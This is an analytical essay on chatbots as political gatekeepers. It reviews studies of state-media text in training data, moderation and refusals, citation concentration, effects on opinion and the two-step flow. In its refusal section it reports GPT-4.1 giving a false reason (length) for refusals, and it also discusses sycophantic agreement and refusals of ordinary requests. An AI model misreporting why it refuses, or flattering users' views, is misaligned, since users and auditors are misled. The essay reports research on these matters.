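Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether the proposed inheritance tax is fair. The first gate is the training data, which was selected months before she asked. If most of the text about such taxes came from one side, the model starts with that side's facts and phrases, much as Mr. Gates started with whatever the news agencies had sent him.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public collection of training data for language models, looking for passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government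 or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the material.

The team then further trained a small open model on such articles. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The team couldn't run this test on commercial models, so it compared their answers across languages instead. GPT-3.5 described China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also described the government more favourably where the state controlled the media more tightly.

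The comparison of countries shows only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone. Together, the studies make a good case that a government can influence a chatbot it neither owns nor regulates. The commercial models in the paper are old, but Solomon Messing, one of its authors, reports that newer ones complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates. This shows that the text was in their training data, but doesn't by itself show that their answers lean further.

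Post-training is the second gate. The developer might train the model to present both sides of a tax dispute, or to avoid the word "fair". Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, call this "passive" moderation and give an example of it misfiring. After Google tuned Gemini to show diverse people in its images, it generated images of black Nazi officers.

Refusal can come from the model itself or from what Stanusch and colleagues call "active" moderation, a separate layer that blocks an answer and substitutes a stock reply. Microsoft appears to have added such a layer to Copilot for election questions in May 2024. Copilot told users it couldn't respond to the topic and suggested Bing's search results instead.

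If nothing blocks the voter's question, the system either searches the web or answers from its training alone. In the German study, about two-thirds of the first questions people chose for themselves triggered a search. Without a search, the answer cannot include last week's revenue estimate.

The fifth gate is the choice of sources when a chatbot runs a search, and few sources get through. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the average number of links per answer ranged from 1.3 for GPT-4o-mini to 4.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, although the researchers had told every model to cite its sources. Models that cited sources more often were not reliably more accurate.

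The last gate is writing the answer. The system may retrieve a ministry document that gives both the revenue estimate and the number of affected farms, then include only the number of farms in its two-hundred-word answer.

### A page of links and a finished answer

A conventional search engine is also a gatekeeper, because it decides which pages to list and in what order. But it leaves the last two gates to the voter, who chooses which pages to open and reads them in their original wording. If the results list pages about the tax from both the finance ministry and a farmers' union, she knows that both exist even if she opens only the union's.

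A chatbot chooses and reads sources for the user. It may show those sources, but few people check them. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) cites an estimate that users click roughly one AI citation link in twenty, well below the rate for ordinary search results. The difference between chatbots and search engines is also shrinking, since Google now places AI summaries above many of its links.

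### What chatbots refuse

Refusals are the easiest form of gatekeeping to audit because a program can count them. Dai and colleagues built one called AI Watchman. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and, every two weeks in the summer of 2025, instructed several models to repeat each page. They chose Wikipedia for its neutral tone, so that a refusal would more likely be due to the subject than the wording.

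GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, DeepSeek's model about 2.6% and GPT-4.1 3.9%. Refusal rates differed widely between subjects. On subjects heavily censored in China, DeepSeek's rate was about 31%, in both English and Chinese, and GPT-5's was 0.4%.

The rates also changed without any announcement. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusals of pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication. Dai and colleagues suggest a possible political motive but can't establish one. The abortion increase came from only two pages, and GPT-5's replies cited medical instructions and dosages in them. A general safety rule about medicines would explain those refusals at least as well as events in Texas.

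White relied on Mr. Gates's account of his own decisions, but a chatbot's account of its refusals is less trustworthy. GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for about 70% of its refusals, including its refusal to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China. Yet on more than 380 occasions it repeated a longer page.

A lower refusal rate may not mean that more information gets through. Newer models sometimes appear to comply but replace or remove part of the text, and Dai and colleagues left such cases out of their refusal rates. Their test also differs greatly from ordinary use, because voters rarely ask a chatbot to recite encyclopedia text, and the team used developer interfaces rather than the ChatGPT website. AI Watchman is therefore better at detecting policy changes than at estimating how often users encounter refusals.

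Before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, Stanusch and colleagues put election questions to Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages. They found major inconsistencies in what the chatbots blocked. A chatbot could therefore answer one citizen's question but block the same question from another citizen of the same country who asked it in a different language.

### The 2024 election, day by day

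The most thorough record of how models change during a campaign covers models that developers have since replaced. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, making more than 12,000 prompts.

The campaign should not have affected the answers to some questions, such as what a candidate's voting record was before 2024. If those answers changed, the likely cause was a change in the model. Cen and colleagues found both gradual drifts and sudden shifts. Some coincided with announced updates, and others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild, but they persisted and affected many questions.

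The models' answers also varied with what users said about themselves, for example that they were Democrats or Hispanic. Gemini models varied most and GPT models least. Many models refused to predict the winner when asked directly, but the same models would estimate how different groups of voters would answer exit polls, and Cen and colleagues could calculate an implied winner from those estimates. The implied winner was sometimes Harris and sometimes Trump, depending on the poll question. Cen and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues, reached the models through developers' interfaces, so people who used the public chatbots may have seen different answers.

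### Whom the answers mention

A chatbot can also filter information by skewing an answer rather than refusing to give one. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, looked for skews before the same two elections. Their automated users visited four search engines from five European countries and 15 American counties and collected about 4,360 first pages of results. They also collected 205 answers from ChatGPT and Copilot. The questions were neutral, such as "Who should I vote for".

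For Europe, the researchers counted mentions of parties and politicians. All four search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right most often. It isn't obvious that all parties should be mentioned equally often, so for Google and ChatGPT they also compared the mentions with previous election results, current polls and news coverage. The far right appeared in the search results more often than any of these would predict. The chatbots were more balanced overall, with some signs of extra attention to the far right and the Greens.

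For the United States, the researchers asked Google and two chatbots about issues, and used surveys to classify which party's voters cared more about each one. Google's results favoured issues that matter more to Republicans 83% of the time. Much of that came from the economy, which nearly everyone cares about, and without it the figure was 62%. Neither chatbot's answers were as lopsided.

Damião and colleagues counted a headline warning of a far-right surge as a mention of the far right, just as they counted a party's own website, so mentions don't measure endorsement. The chatbot sample is also small. The 128 European answers come to about 13 per chatbot in each country, before the team removed refusals. The study gives good reason to suspect that search engines skew what people see, which is a reason not to treat a search page as the neutral alternative to a chatbot. It provides too little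 evidence to call the chatbots of 2024 either fair or biased.

### Whom the answers cite

Carragher measured the choice of sources on a much larger scale, using records of how often several AI systems cited thousands of news sites. The measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which regulators use to judge mergers:

**concentration = the sum of each outlet's percentage share, squared**

Suppose three outlets receive 50%, 30% and 20% of a country's news traffic. The index is 2,500 + 900 + 400, or 3,800. If a chatbot gives the same outlets 70%, 20% and 10% of its citations, the index is 4,900 + 400 + 100, or 5,400, so the citations are about 1.4 times as concentrated as the traffic.

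In the main data, the typical ratio ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini, with ChatGPT at 1.35. The most-cited site was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries.

Some of this concentration is unavoidable when an answer has room for only a few links, as Carragher acknowledges. The comparison is also with all traffic to news sites, including visits from people who type in a newspaper's address. A page of search results might be just as concentrated. The prompts, mostly in English, came from questions that Google suggests to its users and were not specifically about politics.

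A second set of data included prompts in many languages. When people asked in their country's own language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. This gap arose because commercial outlets received only 0.61 times the share of citations that their traffic would predict, while state-controlled outlets received 1.01 times theirs. The language of the prompt made a clearer difference, mainly because of Russia and China. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of a country's citations when people asked in its own language and 6.0% when they asked in English. Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in training data, whereas this one appears in the sources that the systems cite.

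Audits have found different political leans in the sources that AI search cites. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) tested a system in Iceland and found that, when it searched the open web, 57% of its links to outlets in a national media survey went to those with right-leaning audiences. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) used a website's ratings of the outlets themselves and found a lean to the left in both AI and conventional search engines. The studies differ in country and measure, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither shows that AI search in general leans one way.

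### How easily users get round a gate

All these audits record a system's output, not its effect on readers, who can ask again or look elsewhere. In follow-up tests, Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the page "Anti-abortion movements", which it had not refused before, another 100 times, and it refused 75 times. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, someone who tries four times has a 68% chance of getting the text at least once. The same model never fully repeated the page "Abortion" in 100 attempts. Readers can also find both pages on Wikipedia.

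Different gatekeepers sometimes produce the same result, perhaps because people can look elsewhere. Luettgau and colleagues found that British adults researching political issues learned about as much from a chatbot as from a search engine. If the chatbot had withheld much important information, its users should have learned less. But the participants were deliberately researching a subject and had time to ask follow-up questions, whereas many ordinary users read one answer and stop.

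Users can also look elsewhere for withheld information only if they notice it is missing. A refusal is obvious, and Copilot's came with directions to a search engine, but a missing revenue estimate is not obvious. Refusals, which researchers can count most easily, may therefore matter least. Omissions probably matter more, but researchers can detect them only by comparing an answer with some standard of what it should have included.

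### What selection does to readers

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether accurate answers can shift opinion when nobody has asked the model to persuade. The Yale-led team had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote with no political instructions or with instructions to take a liberal or conservative perspective. All the summaries were factually accurate. Readers then gave their views on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

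| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |

The ordinary summary moved opinion by 0.1, equivalent to one reader in ten shifting by a single step. That is about half the effect of the deliberately liberal version, which is a lot for a text written without political instructions. But the evidence for this effect is not strong, because it was not significant in any group when Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. The design also can't show which text was slanted, since a conservative tilt in Wikipedia would produce the same gap.

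Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, says in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that he had half expected to find no effect. The team chose little-known events, and he thinks a famous one, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, would probably have produced none. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), he suggests that small effects could compound in people who use chatbots often, but the experiment didn't test this. He also contrasts Wikipedia's open editing with the opaque development of chatbots. For gatekeeping, the difference is that readers can look up who removed a sentence from a Wikipedia article, but no such record exists for a chatbot's answer.

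Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, studied AI summaries that appear alongside ordinary search results. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four disputed health topics. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one at the top or middle of the page that emphasised either benefits or harms.

Attitudes moved towards whichever side the summary emphasised by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. Moving the summary to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on intentions or policy support. The benefit summaries worked best on people who knew little about the topic and people who trusted AI.

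The effect on attitudes was about as large as that of the Yale team's deliberately liberal version. Xu and colleagues also made every summary one-sided, so they measured the effect of a strong tilt, not how often real summaries have one. Still, the other results on the page did not cancel out that effect.

### The nearest field evidence: who controls a feed

Both experiments measured opinions soon after a single session. The closest evidence on the effect of gatekeeping over weeks of normal life comes from social media, where an algorithm chooses which posts people see. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithm's selection to a chronological feed. The change considerably altered the political content these users saw, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

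*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its algorithmic or its chronological feed for about seven weeks. The company was not involved. About a quarter of the users had been on the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test switching the algorithm on as well as off.

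Among people who had been on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Across all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no such effect.

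The two projects therefore conflict less than they seem to. The Meta study tested only the removal of an algorithm, and removing the algorithm on X had no effect either. A small sample is unlikely to explain the null result on X, because about 3,800 people took part in that half of the experiment, compared with about 1,200 in the half that found an effect.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it began following conservative activists, whose posts they would have kept seeing in a chronological feed. Someone who leaves the algorithm after years of use still follows accounts it led them to.

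Other differences may contribute. The platforms and their owners differ, and the Meta study took place three years earlier. Gauthier and colleagues also asked about current events, and opinions on those may move more easily than party loyalty. Like the Meta team, they found no change in partisanship or polarisation. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also react differently from those who kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers can't rule out differences in personality.

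The X experiment shows that whoever controls which messages people see can shift their political opinions without writing any of the messages. The mechanism may not carry over to chatbots, because their users don't build up a list of accounts to follow. The closest equivalent is the record some chatbots keep of preferences and past conversations, which could carry an early skew into later answers. Without such a record, a developer who corrected a skew would correct it for everyone at once, although people would still remember what they had already read.

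## The case that other people still carry most influence

Most experiments on persuasion and selection follow a message only as far as one person. But the woman who learns that the inheritance tax won't apply to her mother's flat may tell her sister, and the man who called the tax theft wanted arguments to use on his brother-in-law. The two-step flow describes how messages spread through conversations like these. If it still holds, a chatbot's influence on the public depends heavily on what its users' friends and relatives make of its answers.

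### What Lazarsfeld's team saw and what they inferred

For *The People's Choice*, Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed about 600 residents of Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November 1940. Because they kept returning to the same people, they could see who changed their voting intention and ask why. On an average day, more people talked about the election than heard a major speech or read about the campaign in a newspaper. Those who decided late or changed their minds were especially likely to say that other people had influenced them.

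The team identified opinion leaders by asking respondents whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas, and whether anyone had recently asked for their advice on a political question. They classed about a fifth of the panel as leaders, and found that these people followed the campaign in the media more closely than the rest.

The team never observed the flow directly. The panel sampled separate individuals, so it seldom contained both the person who gave advice and the person who took it. The team knew that leaders used the media more and that voters credited conversation with influencing them, and inferred the link. Katz (2022), in *His Master's Voice*, recalls that the hypothesis grew out of a suspicion that everyday opinion leaders knew more about the media's political messages than the people they influenced did.

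Katz and Lazarsfeld's *Personal Influence* examined the second step more directly. In 1945 their interviewers asked roughly 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, whether they had recently changed their minds about household purchases, fashion, films or public affairs. They then tried to interview the people the women named as influences. Opinion leaders were much like the people they influenced, and usually belonged to the same family or circle of friends. A woman who was an authority on films had no special standing on politics.

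In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Katz judged that later studies had largely corroborated the hypothesis while refining it. Opinion leaders used the media more, but most of them still got their opinions mainly from other people, so influence could pass through more than two steps. One study in his review mapped friendships among doctors and used pharmacy records to see when each doctor began prescribing a new drug. Doctors with more ties to colleagues started earlier, which suggested that doctors influenced one another.

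In 2001, Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalysed the doctors' data and found that the apparent spread from doctor to doctor vanished once they accounted for the drug companies' marketing. Chatbot research could also mistake the effect of a shared source for personal influence. Two friends who ask the same chatbot about a tax may come to agree without having influenced each other.

### Direct news and the one-step flow

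Facts often reach people without passing through opinion leaders. In 1960, Paul Deutschmann and Wayne Danielson reported that most people had learned of big news events, such as President Eisenhower's stroke, directly from the media, and mostly discussed them with friends afterwards. Defenders of the two-step flow can reply that their theory is about influence rather than information, but that reply is weaker for chatbots, because much of their persuasive effect seems to come from factual claims.

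Some people also have no opinion leader to follow. Using a national survey from the 1968 American election, John Robinson found many who neither gave nor took political advice, so the media had to influence them directly or not at all. *The Two-Step Flow Theory in the Digital Age (2005–2025)* (2025), a review of about 60 studies, objects that leaders and followers are not fixed types. Harff, Stehr and Schmuck (2025), who would rather repair the concept of opinion leadership, report in *Revisiting opinion leadership in the digital realm* that Katz himself eventually wanted to retire it because leaders were so hard to identify.

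In 2006, Lance Bennett and Jarol Manheim argued that the second step was disappearing. Americans had fewer group ties than in Lazarsfeld's day, and campaigns knew enough about individuals to tailor a message to each person's circumstances. The message itself could now explain what a tax would mean for people like the recipient, which a neighbour used to do. Bennett and Manheim called this a one-step flow.

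In the 2025 British experiments, tailoring added very little persuasion, even though chatbots seem well suited to it because users describe their own circumstances. Conversation added much more. This is a problem for Bennett and Manheim's argument if tailoring is what replaces the neighbour, but less of one if the neighbour's main contribution was answering questions.

### Medium, opinion leader or bypass

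A chatbot could be a medium in Lazarsfeld's original sense. A colleague who follows politics might ask it about the inheritance tax and repeat its farm example over lunch, as she might once have repeated something from a newspaper. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 13% of American adults got news from chatbots. Chatbots could influence far more people than that if these users are mostly the ones others consult about politics, but the figure doesn't show whether they are.

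A chatbot could instead take over the colleague's job. The user trusts it, argues with it and gets advice about her own case, as she would with a well-informed friend. But it isn't part of her family, workplace or village, so she can ignore its advice without having to face it afterwards.

Alternatively, the chatbot could bypass other people. If the user settles the question without raising it with anyone else, her friends don't hear the chatbot's claim, and she doesn't hear from the friend who would have told her that most farms are exempt.

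These roles can coexist, even for a single user on different days, but they predict different things:

| Chatbot's main role | Opinions of people who never use one | Political talk with friends | A user's changed opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Change too, through friends who do | Continues, with new material | Lasts if friends accept it |
| Opinion leader | Change little | Continues, with a rival adviser | Fades if friends disagree |
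| Bypass | Change little | Declines | Lasts longer, as fewer friends object |

To show that chatbots bypass other people, researchers would need evidence that people talk to each other about politics less than they would have without a chatbot. Records of chatbot conversations can't provide it. Zu suggests that chatbots receive requests that would otherwise have gone to search engines, agency websites or human helpers, or not been made at all. Almost 65% of the political messages in those records asked for information or an explanation, and many of these probably replaced a web search rather than a conversation with a friend.

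### What an influencer has that a chatbot lacks

*The People's Choice* gave several reasons why personal contact influences voters. It is casual, so people don't put up their guard. A friend can adjust to resistance, reward agreement, or make disagreement unpleasant. People trust someone they know. A neighbour can also take a voter to the polls without convincing him of anything.

A chatbot can adjust to resistance. It can also seem casual, at least until the user learns that it has been instructed to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people this cut its persuasive effect by almost 7 points. The British petition experiments suggest that a chatbot can get people who already agree to act. It mostly lacks a friend's power to reward and punish.

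Social media influencers are a useful comparison because they also reach a mass audience while seeming like acquaintances. Harff and colleagues start from Katz's criteria for an opinion leader, which are the values a person represents, what they know and whom they know. They then place leaders on two scales, status and personal communication. On status, influencers can seem like ordinary people to their followers because they built their own following with tools anyone can use, whereas a film star owes her fame to studios and agents. Personal communication means how much leaders reveal about their lives and how much they reply. Influencers have too many followers to talk with each one, so they mostly reply to the group, and people who only watch may still feel closer to them.

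A chatbot is more responsive than any influencer. But it has no personal life to reveal, and it reached its audience through a large company, so its status is closer to a film star's. If similarity and closeness matter as much as Harff and colleagues think, a chatbot should be a poor opinion leader. Their typology is a theoretical argument, however, and the persuasion experiments are some evidence against it. Chatbots were more persuasive than canvassers and champion debaters in typed conversation, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot was no more persuasive when it posed as a human. But those human persuaders were strangers too, and no experiment has yet compared a chatbot with someone the participant is close to, such as a sister.

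A chatbot may also become associated with a group by reputation. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied about 1.67 million requests for fact-checks on X. Users who asked xAI's Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while users who asked Perplexity, a rival, were more likely to be Democrats. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, when participants knew which chatbot had written a fact-check, their responses split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity. So for some Americans Grok already has something like Katz's "who one is". This both helps and limits its influence, because the other party's supporters discount what it writes.

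Developers could even imitate social pressure. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants shared a conversation with a second AI agent. They changed their attitudes more when that agent visibly accepted the argument than when it resisted. The effect was stronger after an icebreaker session with the agents. Ordinary chatbots don't include a second agent, but nothing technical prevents developers from adding one.

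### Whether people pass the answers on

Nobody appears to have tracked a political claim from a chatbot to a user and then to that user's friends. The clearest evidence that people pass on anything from chatbots concerns vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed unscripted talk in more than 800,000 podcast episodes for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). Early versions of ChatGPT used the word "delve" often. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology episodes containing the word was about 44% higher than the team would otherwise have expected.

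In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23%.

People adopt a word much more easily than an opinion, and we can't tell from the podcasts whether a speaker got "delve" from ChatGPT or from another person. But use of "delve" later fell back below the expected level, while use of "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high. The fall coincided with a newer model and with growing awareness that "delve" was a sign of AI writing. If speakers dropped the word out of embarrassment, listeners were limiting what speakers took from a chatbot, as we would expect from the two-step flow.

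People who share chatbot conversations seem to pick unusually political and opinionated ones. In Zu's records, 18.7% of the conversations that users had chosen to share by link were political, compared with 3.3% and 3.9% in the two other collections. A quarter of the political messages in the shared collection expressed an opinion or an argument, compared with 9.4% overall. Another 13% of all political messages asked for help with writing. Some of that text presumably went to other people, though some of it, such as a letter to the tax office, would hardly count as personal influence.

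### Grok's public replies

On X, users can tag Grok in a thread and it replies in public, so an answer can reach third parties without anyone repeating it. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. About 80% of the requests responded to an existing post, and 38% of the exchanges concerned politics. Grok typically answered within three minutes, but the median answer appeared on screens only 44 times and got no likes, reposts or replies. Bobek and colleagues conclude that the person who asked is usually the main reader.

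A few answers may have had enormous audiences without affecting the median, and those could account for most of the total reach. The same study's finding that 77% of users asked Grok only once probably overstates how casually people use it. The study used a random sample of Grok's replies, which could easily have missed a regular user's other requests.

People who question a chatbot in public often want backing more than information. In *‘Grok, is this true?’*, Paisana, Couraceiro and Vasconcelos (2026) classified 525 replies that brought Grok into threads under posts by Portuguese parties and their leaders before the May 2025 election. Only 12.8% were attempts to learn or verify something. Nearly half were innuendo, meaning neutral-looking questions that implied a verdict, and about 31% moralised about politicians or stereotyped their ideology. One typical request told Grok to explain to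 a party leader why a policy doesn't work. Paisana and colleagues call this "argumentation by proxy", in which the user gets the chatbot to make the accusation and avoids some of the responsibility for it.

This resembles the medium role, except that the user already has an opinion and asks a chatbot to support it. The study covers only the requests, so it doesn't show whether Grok complied or whether any onlooker changed their mind. Only about a tenth of Portuguese people use X, and they are more interested in politics than most. People who use chatbots in private, without an audience, may ask for quite different things.

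### Talking to a chatbot before talking to a person

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to reproducing both steps in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. They had 83 people, recruited from particular universities and colleges, discuss whether economic growth helps protect the environment. Each participant first talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that always disagreed, always agreed or gave both sides, and then discussed the same question by text with a person.

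| Chatbot's behaviour | Participants who changed position after the chatbot | Later exchanges in which they agreed with the person | Trust in the chatbot, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always disagreed | 59% | 31% | 4.6 |
| Gave both sides | 31% | 39% | 5.5 |
| Always agreed | 33% | 49% | 5.2 |

The chatbot that changed the most minds was the one people trusted least. This fits the idea of a chatbot as a source of arguments better than the idea of a chatbot as a trusted opinion leader. But a third of participants changed position even after a chatbot had agreed with everything they wrote, so some of the changes probably came from people reconsidering, or answering an open question differently the second time. The difference in position changes between the disagreeing and agreeing chatbots was not statistically significant.

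The conversation with a person was also less natural than it sounds, because the partner was a research assistant following a script, who always disagreed at first and then steered towards consensus. Song and colleagues found a significant difference in how often people agreed with this partner, depending on whether they had first talked to an agreeing or a disagreeing chatbot. But they treated 502 exchanges from only 83 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

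Most importantly for the two-step flow, the experiment measured participants' positions before and after the chatbot conversation, but not after the human discussion. It therefore can't show whether the other person reversed the chatbot's effect or whether participants passed on its arguments. It does give some reason to think a chatbot's manner can carry over into the next conversation.

### The spiral of silence

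Other people can influence someone without speaking. In Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence, fear of isolation keeps people from voicing unpopular views. She tested this by asking Germans to imagine a long train journey with a stranger who brought up a controversial subject, then asking whether they would join the conversation.

*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) found the same reluctance on Reddit, a site of topic-based forums. In its politics forum, participants rated their likelihood of sharing a view at 3.15 on average if they thought it matched the majority's and 1.68 if they thought it didn't. In the conservative forum, the figures were 3.98 and 3.10, so the strength of the effect varied considerably between forums.

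People can air such views to a chatbot. DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts tell chatbots things they keep from other people* reports a survey in which 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from close friends, parents or medical professionals. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, and its question was about secrets in general, but the result suggests that many users feel safe confiding in a chatbot.

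Discussing politics with a chatbot could make people more or less willing to speak up in public. A woman in a farming village who privately thinks the inheritance tax is fair might rehearse her case with a chatbot and then feel ready to make it in the pub. Or she might feel she has already had her say and stay quiet. Song and colleagues' results lean slightly against the first outcome. Participants whose chatbot had backed them up then agreed more with a person who opposed them, and did not disagree noticeably more or less often. But that person was friendly, anonymous and trying to reach consensus, and people in a pub may not be.

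Private conversations could also distort people's sense of what others think. If a sycophantic chatbot regularly agrees with someone's rare opinion, he may come to believe that the opinion is common. By Noelle-Neumann's logic, he would then speak up more, others would hear the opinion more often, and it might spread. A chatbot that treated the same opinion as eccentric would have the opposite effect. Researchers could test this by asking people, before and after a conversation, what share of the country agrees with them. Persuasion experiments have mostly asked only what participants themselves think.

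### Whether friends pull opinions back

Katz and Lazarsfeld, like Klapper, thought that family and friends hold a person's opinions in place, and some good early evidence supports this. In 1952, Harold Kelley and Edmund Volkart published an experiment in which an outsider criticised the Boy Scouts' emphasis on camping and woodcraft. The boys who most valued belonging to their troop changed their attitudes least.

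Lewin's wartime research on food also suggests that people are influenced by those around them. After a lecture on unfamiliar meats, 3% of the women in the audience later served one they had never served before. Among women who discussed the subject as a group and decided together, 32% did. The group sessions ended with a show of hands, so public commitment may have mattered as much as discussion, but a chatbot normally provides neither a group to talk with nor witnesses to a commitment.

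On this view, a user who turns against a tax during a chat should drift back once she is among friends who support it. In the persuasion experiments, opinions do drift most of the way back within a month, but forgetting or losing interest in the subject would produce the same pattern. If friends were the cause, the effect should fade faster in people who often talk politics with friends who disagree. The follow-up figures can't test this because they are averages across people with all sorts of friends. Friends can't explain everything in any case, since a small effect seems to last for months.

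When a chatbot's effect on one person fades, the opinion may have spread to other people. Suppose five friends hold the same view of a tax, and a chatbot moves one of them by 10 points. The friends then talk until they agree again, with everyone's opinion counting equally, and all five end up 2 points from where they began. A researcher who follows up only with the chatbot's user will record that 80% of the effect has disappeared, but the total movement is still 10 points, divided among five people, four of whom never used the chatbot.

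The total also depends on which friend asked the chatbot. If she is the opinion leader and her view counts for 40% of the group's, everyone moves by 4 points and the total doubles to 20. If she is a follower whose view counts for 15%, everyone moves by 1.5 points and the total falls to 7.5. Real friends don't average their opinions this consistently, and some would tell her she was wrong. Even so, the arithmetic is a reason to interview users' friends as well as the users.

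The argument from groups also assumes that the other members' views stay the same. If all five friends ask the same chatbot and it moves each of them 10 points in the same direction, the group's consensus moves too, so it won't pull anyone back to their old view.

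## Whether millions of conversations add up to one message

Five friends who ask the same chatbot about a tax will shift their views in the same direction only if it leans the same way with all of them. If it agrees with each of them, they may end up further apart. Across a whole country, a chatbot that leans the same way with everyone has small effects that add up, as powerful-effects theory predicts for consonant messages. If it adapts to each user, it mostly reinforces what people already think, as the limited-effects model predicts.

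### Ten thousand persuaders and one chatbot

Suppose ten thousand people, including canvassers, columnists and relatives, talk to voters about the inheritance tax, some arguing for it and others against. Each person's lean is the number of points by which they move their listeners' support for the tax, on a scale from 0 to 100. The leans centre on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds fall between −5 and +5.

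If nobody's lean depends on anybody else's, most of the differences cancel. The typical size of the group's average lean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people:

**5 ÷ √10,000 = 0.05 points**

Now suppose one chatbot has all these conversations instead, with a lean of 0.5 points. That is a tenth of the typical person's lean, and far too small to notice in a conversation. But because the chatbot leans the same way every time, the effect doesn't cancel out, and it moves average opinion about ten times as far as the ten thousand people do.

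The comparison is a little unfair to the chatbot, because people's leans are rarely independent. Columnists read each other, and canvassers work from a party's script. If the leans of any two persuaders have a correlation of *r*, the formula becomes:

**5 × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ 10,000)**

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the group's average lean to about 0.5 points, as much as the chatbot's. Human persuasion therefore cancels out much less than in the simple version. The chatbot is still unusual because a single company controls the shared lean.

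Rival chatbots' leans could also cancel out, but there are few rivals. Comscore puts the shares at 50% for ChatGPT, 30% for Gemini and 20% for five other assistants. If each chatbot had an independent lean of about 0.5 points, and the five small ones had equal shares, the average lean across all prompts would typically be about 0.3 points. Competition would then remove less than half of the lean, and even less if the companies' models lean the same way.

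### Different effects with the same average

A chatbot can consistently favor one side while adapting to its users. In this invented example, supporters of the tax start at 70 on the 100-point scale, opponents start at 30, and the two groups are the same size.

| Effect of the chatbot | Supporters | Opponents | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Moves everyone up by 0.5 | 70.5 | 30.5 | 50.5 | 40 |
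| Moves everyone 3 points further towards their own side | 73 | 27 | 50 | 46 |
| Does both | 73.5 | 27.5 | 50.5 | 46 |
| Moves everyone a tenth of the way towards 55 | 68.5 | 32.5 | 50.5 | 36 |

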